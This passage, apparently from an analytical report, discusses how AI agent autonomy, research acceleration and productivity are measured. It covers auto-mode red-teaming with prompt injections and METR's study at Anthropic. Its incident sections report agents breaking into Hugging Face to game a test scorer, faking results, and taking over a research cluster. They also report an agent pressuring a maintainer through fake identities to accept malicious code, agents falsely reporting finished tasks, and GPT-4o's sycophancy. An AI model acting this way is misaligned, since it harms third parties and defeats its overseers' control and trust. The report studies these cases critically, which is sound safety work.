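Two outside companies also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented examples of harmful behavior. The share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested whether hidden instructions on web pages and in other material could hijack the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models provided nearly all of the protection. The 720 attempts came from 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If the repeats add no information, the 95% upper bound on the success rate for new scenarios of the same kind is about 4%.

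The vendor, which benefits when customers let agents do more, supplied or commissioned all of this evidence. For example, Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though they chose the mode themselves. The tester study is specific enough for others to repeat, preferably with less obvious dangers and with developers working on their own code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

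### Success on real research assignments

Run lengths and approval rates don't show whether the agent did the work properly. In November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for tasks that its own researchers give to agents. Between March and October, the share that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

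These figures depend on estimates. According to OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, the human working times were estimated, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures. Leaving out uncertain outcomes can greatly affect the reported success rate. If 37 tasks in a hundred clearly succeed, 43 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes. A classifier could miss some of the same mistakes.

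Success also varies widely by type of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives these rates:

| Task | Completed without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

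OpenAI warns that part of the rise in the overall success rate may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of assignments, and the rest was code for serving models, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents did not improve. In September, OpenAI reported especially noticeable growth since January in monitoring and technical help, the tasks on which agents do best. The rise could also understate the agents' improvement, because researchers give better agents harder work.

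The figure counts only tasks without intervention, so it measures exercised autonomy. When a researcher steps in, nobody learns whether the agent would have recovered. Suppose agents finish 35 tasks in a hundred alone and another 35 after somebody helps. Their success rate with no help available could be anywhere from 35% to 70%, depending on how many of the helped tasks they would have finished alone. The example is realistic, since over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data involved at least one intervention.

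Agents' total running time has grown much faster than their success rates. Daily running time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days, and by mid-October over two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. At that level, a researcher who supervises for a full eight-hour day can spend only about ten minutes on each hour of agent work.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

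In his November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the energy and technology writer Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He puts the 80% time horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's, covering a single period, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model.

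Naam bases the benchmark side of the comparison on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's data, a gain of about five points on this index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Extending that rule to the latest models gives horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its own figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times as long. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

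That claim depends heavily on the choice of 80%. METR's curve has two unknowns, so two success rates are enough to fix it. If we treat OpenAI's two groups of tasks as three-hour and six-hour tasks, its published figures give:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 54 minutes | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 80% horizon (extrapolated) | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes |

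The 80% horizon barely moved, which agrees with Naam. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's benchmark. The calculation is crude and doesn't adjust for changes in the task mix, but it shows that the same records can support a conclusion of slow or fast progress, depending on which horizon is used.

The difference arises because success rose more on the longer tasks, which made the curve shallower. Errors in the estimated working times would also make the curve too shallow. If some tasks labeled as 15 minutes really take two hours, agents will fail many of them, and the 80% horizon will be too short even for an excellent agent. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised still needs the 80% horizon, because a failure does the same harm whatever caused it. The 50% horizon is better for forecasting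 capability because it depends less on a few failures at easy tasks.

The size of the gap also depends on whose working time is used. METR timed skilled people "without task-specific context" (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). Naam mentions estimates that an expert could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert and the full factor of ten applies, the gaps shrink from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. With a factor of three, they are still 11 and 14. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, so it isn't clear how much of this correction is justified.

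Extrapolation also explains part of the gap. The longest measured 80% horizon Naam cites is four hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though OpenAI's October figures come from newer models, which should do better.

Some gap would probably remain after all these corrections, because real research is less well specified than benchmark tasks. Epoch AI's *toward an onet for ai rnd* contrasts training a small model with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, when nobody has defined success. Naam therefore has good reason to say that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean an agent can reliably finish several hours of real research. The records give much weaker support to his claim that capability is growing far more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

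Naam acknowledges that METR and the forecasters who relied on its data had expected some gap. METR's investigation at Anthropic challenges his picture of slow progress more directly. Zvi discussed it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* before Naam's essay appeared. METR estimated that capabilities there had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Naam responds by citing the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

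Research can speed up even when agents have short horizons on real tasks, because an unreliable agent still saves time when its failures are quick to spot. In contrast to METR's account of Anthropic, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that the company's research as a whole had not sped up significantly, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved.

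## Measuring output in firms and AI laboratories

Google found that AI can automate parts of a company's research without speeding up the whole. This can happen because a finished piece of software needs an idea, code, a review, a release and users, and AI may speed up only some of these steps. To learn how useful AI is to an organization, researchers have to measure the organization's finished output.

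### From lines of code to software that people use

The largest study of this kind covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined data on the developers' work with records of their AI use. They compared the change in each developer's activity after adopting a tool with the change among similar developers. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. The total gain was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

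The gains were much smaller at later steps. Two summaries of the paper, by MIT Sloan and the trade publication LeadDev, give these increases:

| What the researchers counted | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for others to accept) | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% (MIT Sloan) or 20% (LeadDev) |
| App downloads and user reviews | No corresponding increase |

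METR assigned tools at random in its developer trials, but nobody did so here, so the timing of adoption could distort all of these figures. Suppose a developer normally makes 10 commits a week, but 20 a week during a busy month. If she starts using an agent as a busy month begins, the agent will appear to have raised her output by 100% even if it did nothing. Matching her with someone with a similar earlier record doesn't solve this. The counts near the top of the table are also easy to inflate, since an agent may write ten lines where a person would write three, or save its work more often.

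This kind of bias would probably raise the figures in every row, so it doesn't easily explain why the gains shrink from one step to the next. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking to "weak links", steps that still depend on people and hold back the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is close to zero, the value at which neither can replace the other at all.

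A standard formula shows how severe the limit is. Let A and H be AI and human effort relative to their starting levels, and suppose both matter equally at the start (an assumption made here for simplicity). With an elasticity of 0.25,

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. If AI effort becomes unlimited, output rises by only 26%. If AI effort rises by 180% and human effort rises by 20%, output rises by 47%. A firm in this position would gain far more from hiring reviewers than from buying a better coding agent.

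The formula treats the elasticity as fixed, but it may not be. If an agent learns to do the reviewing or to find out what customers want, that task no longer limits output as much, and the earlier gains in coding start to raise output.

The lack of growth in downloads is harder to interpret. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. People have limited time for apps, so total usage might stay flat even if the apps got better. New apps also take time to find users, and software that a firm builds for its own staff never appears in an app store. But if AI had helped developers make many more apps that people wanted, one would expect at least some increase in downloads.

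Even popular software may not raise the profits of the firm that made it. If every competitor uses the same tools to release 30% more features, customers get better products and no firm gains an advantage. Earnings are therefore a poor measure of usefulness to society, although they are close to what an investor wants to know.

### A company that doubled its reviewers' workload

Review is one of the human steps that can slow the rest of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company before and after the "2x mandate" in its subtitle, apparently an instruction to double output. AI came to write about 90% of the company's pull requests. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much work.

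The company kept up by letting more pull requests skip human review. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end of the period. If these shares apply to all of them, the number without human review rose ninefold, from 11 to 99.

Some evidence suggests that quality held up. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, grew by a factor of 1.4 per developer, while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8, so reverts per pull request fell by about 22%. But a revert happens only if somebody notices the problem. Suppose 50 changes in a thousand are bad and people notice 80% of them, which gives 40 reverts. If the number of bad changes rises to 60 and people notice only 52%, there are about 31 reverts, so the revert rate falls by 22% even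 though the code is worse. When a company reviews less of its code, its revert rate becomes weaker evidence that the code is sound.

The growth in volume also overstates AI's contribution. Pull requests per developer rose much less than the total, so hiring or something else probably explains part of the 3.1 figure. The mandate to double output could also inflate the count, because developers can meet it by splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

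After the mandate, AI-written changes that received human review took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance than other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments. Perhaps reviewers trust them less, or developers give AI the more complicated changes.

Review has also declined outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects, with 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. By the end of the period, 17% showed traces of AI use, and the true share is probably higher because much AI use leaves no trace. Human review became less common as signs of automation increased, and reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, even on changes with no sign of AI.

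People review AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor instead of by change, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. In a fixed group of active code repositories it fell only to about 40%, so part of the decline comes from new projects, where people review a smaller share of changes.

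### METR's investigation at Anthropic

An AI laboratory is a useful place to look for organization-wide gains because its staff use the newest models and its main product is scored on tests. On November 5, 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR worked with Anthropic for about 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Zvi, who quotes the report at length, it got data on most of what it had asked for, including:

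- test scores for unreleased models
- computing power used for training, and improvements in the efficiency of the methods
- staff numbers, and which employees had contributed to which advances
- code output and spending on agents
- internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff

In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows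 for doubts about the index.

METR measured the growth of autonomous capability on tests as a sign of how productive the laboratory is. This is reasonable for a company whose main output is better models, but the measure has the same weaknesses as the tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. Scores have risen faster even if both caveats hold, but the caveats would affect how much a buyer of Anthropic's models, or someone worried about them, should infer from that.

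### How the estimate changes with the analysis

The estimated acceleration depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 because it added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

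Those extra models also help to show whether progress jumped once or accelerated lastingly. Zvi notes that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no change in pace otherwise. A single jump and a lasting acceleration can produce the same total gain over a year, but they lead to different forecasts. When an index that normally rises by 15 points a year gains 30, it should gain 15 the following year if the extra points came from a single jump, or 30 if its pace has doubled. The internal scores fit a lasting acceleration better, although outsiders have only a few months of them.

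The measured acceleration also depends on the starting date. Suppose the index rises steadily by 15 points a year until October 2025, then gains 8 points in the next six months and 20 in the six months after that. Dating the change to October gives an acceleration of about 1.9 times, while dating it to the following April gives about 2.6 times. An analyst who picks the date after seeing the data can therefore influence the result.

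According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This is reassuring because researchers who look for an effect have many chances to choose an analysis that shows it, and METR seems not to have been looking for one.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and Infobae reports METR's tentative estimate as about 80%. METR says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

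That last concession means Imas and Garicano's explanation, faster growth in spending and other inputs, could still be right. METR's finding about training compute rules out one input, but a laboratory also spends money on staff, data and computing power for experiments. METR had figures for several of these, so its judgment deserves more weight than one based on public data. The two explanations could also both be right, but for different months. To decide between them, outsiders would need to know how fast each input grew, which is among the information Anthropic is least willing to publish.

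Anthropic had been more cautious in its August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic also lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. METR reviewed both the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

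Part of this disagreement arises because METR compares the current pace of research with an earlier one, while Anthropic's statement compares it with what the pace would be without AI. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without the additional help from AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI has made research about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). METR's central estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's claim that AI has not yet doubled the speed of research.

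But Anthropic's staff already had AI tools during the earlier period. If those tools were making research 20% faster then, the pace without AI would now be about 1, and AI would have doubled it after all. Small changes in assumptions that nobody can check can move the estimated speedup above or below a factor of two.

This matters because Anthropic has used a doubling as its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", one of the warning signs in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she reads the report and the policy as suggesting that the threshold for dramatic acceleration has been crossed. A threshold that depends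 on such an uncertain estimate isn't enough by itself to decide whether new precautions are due. A company could allow for the error by setting a lower threshold, so that it acts when the speedup might plausibly be twofold, without waiting for proof.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on redacted material.

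Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing the causes of the speedup would be commercially costly and might give competitors a roadmap. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

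His reason is plausible, but it also means that readers have to trust METR's judgment. They have some reason to, since METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies do give it access to their models and free use of them. A greater concern is that METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Zvi suggests that the hidden evidence strengthens the case. He may be right, but readers can't tell by how much, or whether another team would have interpreted the evidence differently. A second evaluator with the same access could test this without publishing any secrets.

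### Staff who feel twelve times as productive

The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these ratings as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because a gain in one person's productivity isn't the same as a gain in the company's.

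The two numbers can be reconciled in theory. Suppose 52% of the time it takes to make an advance is spent on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other 48% on things it doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The advance then takes 0.48 + 0.52/12, or about 0.52, of the original time, so the company moves 1.9 times as fast. People could therefore be right about how much AI speeds up their own work, even though the company as a whole speeds up much less.

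If so, the company would be close to its limit, since even infinitely fast staff would raise the figure only to about 2.1. But METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. If no such limit is near, the more likely explanation is that the staff greatly overestimate how much AI helps them.

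Workers' own estimates can overstate how much AI increases their output. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People may also count time saved on extras, such as data dashboards, that they would never have made by hand. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey cited in it gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

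Self-ratings elsewhere are much lower. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the question, and 3 times in speed. Asked the same question about three dates, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group surveyed, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

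Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier figure of a fourfold productivity gain. Its low-confidence estimate is that Mythos had the same effect as making staff work about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times as fast for research engineering alone. It also suggests that well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

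Counts of code have the same problem as self-ratings, although they seem more objective. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as good as before, this increase implies that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree.

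In a simple model, a researcher always divides her time in the same way between coding and everything else. If coding takes up a share f of her time, producing eight times as much useful code multiplies her output by 8ᶠ. Her output doubles if coding takes a third of her time and grows by a factor of about 2.8 if it takes half. If the extra lines are worth less, so that eight times the code is only three times as useful, her output rises by only 44% when coding takes a third of her time.

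The gain in productivity therefore depends on the quality of the lines, which there is good reason to doubt. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain. The GitHub developers produced slightly more than eight times as many lines with AI but only 20% to 30% more releases. An AI laboratory differs in that much of its code runs experiments that never become a product, but an organization can clearly produce eight times the code and deliver only a little more.

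### Who leads the research

METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If METR is right about the cause of the speedup, AI has been extremely useful to Anthropic while people still directed the work.

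An AI system can save time by doing part of a task, even when it can't finish the task. Suppose a researcher has ten assignments that take four hours each, and an agent does the first two hours of work on each one. She finishes twice as many assignments in a week, although the agent has completed none by itself. A test that counted only unaided completions would give the agent a score of zero. OpenAI's success rates on real research assignments don't measure this kind of help either, because they leave out the tasks where someone had to step in.

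In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This is a measure of exercised autonomy, and it is consistent with what METR's interviewees said, since Claude still leads only a minority of the work and does so under supervision.

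Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model might give Claude too much credit, for example by accepting an agent's account of what it had done. The low starting figure limits how common such mistakes could have been in February, since a rater that wrongly gave Claude the lead in a tenth of all work would have reported at least 10%. But mistakes could become more common as Claude does more of each project, because it is harder to tell who led when both sides did a lot. Researchers could check this with little effort by rating a sample of projects without seeing the model's answers.

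Claude can lead 26% of projects without having taken over any work that people used to do. Suppose people still lead 100 projects, as they did in February, and Claude now leads 35 new ones that nobody would have had time for. Claude's share is then 35 out of 135, or 26%. Whether the company moves faster depends on what those 35 projects are worth.

Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. The trend may well continue for a while, and METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. But laboratories probably hand over the easiest work first. OpenAI's agents completed most of their monitoring tasks but only a quarter of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models. The second half of the work could therefore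 take much longer to automate than the first.

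## Incident reports

Success rates and productivity figures are averages over many tasks, so one disastrous run barely changes them. Investigators writing an incident report reconstruct a single event step by step, usually from logs.

One well-documented incident proves that a system can do something, and the logs often show what led to it. But one incident doesn't show how often such incidents happen. If an agent breaks into another company's computers once, the report reads much the same whether the developer had run a thousand such agents or ten million. Investigators also choose cases because something went wrong, so even a large collection of reports gives no failure rate unless somebody also counts the runs without incidents.

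### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI summarized its own investigation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account for METR, with help from Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

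The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each requires an agent to break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve data as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve through the specified weakness. On July 8, an agent stuck on such a task began leaving messages for other agents in a shared internal software service. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some became coordinators. They also got onto the internet, where one found exposed Hugging Face credentials that still worked. On July 11, agents used these credentials and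 previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, AI agents ran code on 41 production systems and copied four private code repositories. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and a few of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol.

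### What the agents were trying to do

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as "a primary driver." Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that scored the test.

Many of the agents had already worked out how to produce the right proof for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the proof, so they looked for something at Hugging Face that would help them fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. These agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, and the attack didn't improve any agent's score.

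Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could give several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
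| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified the scorer as the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or records as the main reason for about 30. Wijk and colleagues say that the two reasons were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the classifications closely. It therefore seems safe to say, from what the agents wrote and then did, that most were trying to pass a test, but less safe to say which kind of help they mainly sought.

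### What the attack shows about each property

The attack is strongest as evidence of exercised autonomy. Agents worked for days on a plan that no person had given them, and exercised much more autonomy than OpenAI had granted. A rating based on their permissions would have put them near the bottom of the scale, but a permission limits what an agent does only if the agent respects it or the software enforces it.

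The attack also shows a kind of autonomous capability that tests of single agents miss. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

The evidence about conduct is almost as strong. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join, but ethical doubts rarely stopped the rest. No agent alerted a person, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked some of the recorded results of their own actions. The fakes investigators found were small tests of a way to fool the scorer, and there was little sign of agents trying to hide from people.

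These models were clearly not trustworthy enough for unsupervised security work in this setup, but it is less certain how far this applies to other setups. In an evaluation that OpenAI built afterwards, ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. This is a large improvement, but the remaining risk depends on the starting rate. If agents compromised infrastructure in 10% of runs without the harness and instructions, a 100-fold reduction would still leave about 1,000 such runs in every million.

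The agents also gained a good deal of influence through access to other people's computers. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample mentioned wanting infrastructure or credentials, which fits instrumental convergence, since a password helps with many tasks. But this is only weak evidence that they wanted lasting influence. Nearly all of them had a short-term reason, the test. Some also gave up their own runs so that other agents could learn something, which doesn't look like self-preservation. When their Hugging Face credentials stopped working, some reported this to the others or waited.

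Some evidence points the other way. In June, an agent created a lasting account on the internal software service. After Hugging Face shut the agents out, some of them gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Wijk and colleagues examined events only up to July 13, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse. In METR's terms, the attack proves that the agents had means and opportunity, but the only motive it clearly shows is passing the test.

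None of this work was useful to OpenAI. Persistence can make an agent useful on a hard job, but it was also one of the causes of the attack, because the agents rarely gave up when a task was impossible.

### Tracing the causes

OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. This is good evidence that impossible tasks helped cause the attack. Agents on such tasks also tended to run for a long time, which gave them more chances to find the board.

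People had chances to intervene. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

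Changing any one of these might have prevented the attack, but a single case can't show which mattered most. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the tests, changing one thing at a time, much as OpenAI did when it added the normal harness and instructions.

The number of attackers doesn't give a useful rate either. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so if there were at least 20,000, at most 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. But the attackers included 58% of the 1,200 agents on the message board, and over 90% of the 533 already established there when the attack began. The agents also influenced each other, so the attack is closer to one event involving 700 agents than to 700 independent decisions.

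### UK AISI's 122 runs

Less than two weeks after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, a test at UK AISI went wrong as well. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. This is stronger evidence of an agent deceiving people than anything in the Hugging Face transcripts, although UK AISI can't be certain when the agent understood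 that its actions were real.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this figure depends heavily on which models UK AISI tested and how often:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If UK AISI had run every model equally often and each model's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 3.4%. If it had tested only Mythos 5, the rate would have been 21%.

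The rate also depends on the setup. UK AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, turned off the developers' filters, and did not tell the agents to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the task. That doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents did the same with correct instructions. The runs also weren't fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

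The 8% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary use. At that rate, a company running 10,000 coding sessions a day would have about 800 such incidents, but UK AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behavior outside testing.

### Agents with more permission than judgment

Unlike the agents at OpenAI, which went beyond what they were allowed to do, the agents that Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied in *Agents of Chaos* were given more freedom than they had the judgment to use safely. The researchers gave six agents email accounts, a chat service, long-term memory and unrestricted use of a command line on their own virtual machines. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

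The paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information, and reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. One agent was trying to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting the email that contained it, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

Shapira and colleagues place these agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. Level 2 agents can carry out well-defined parts of a task, but unlike level 3 agents, they can't recognize when a situation is beyond their competence and hand control to a person. The agents' owners had given them permissions that would be risky even for a level 3 agent.

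The agents usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners told them to work independently. An agent can therefore ask for help often and still fail to ask when it matters most. Records of how often agents ask questions need careful interpretation because they measure exercised autonomy, not judgment.

As Shapira and colleagues say, one counterexample is often enough to prove that a vulnerability exists. But a study in which twenty people tried to break six agents can't show how often an ordinary user would have the same trouble, especially because the software itself had faults. The paper also describes attacks that failed, such as one where an agent refused to help fake an email's sender, which makes it more informative than a list of the agents' failures.

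### GPT-4o's influence

A system can have a lot of influence with almost no autonomy. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In an account published that May, OpenAI explained that several training changes had together weakened the signal that limited flattery. One change rewarded replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and people who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. By these measures the model looked more useful, but it had become less trustworthy as a source of advice. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

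The model only answered messages, but about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the flattery had led one in 10,000 of them to make a bad decision, that would have been 50,000 people.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. GPT-4o took no action to prevent its removal, but its users' attachment was enough to change the company's decision. This is a clear case of a model having influence, but it is not evidence that the model could or would seek influence.

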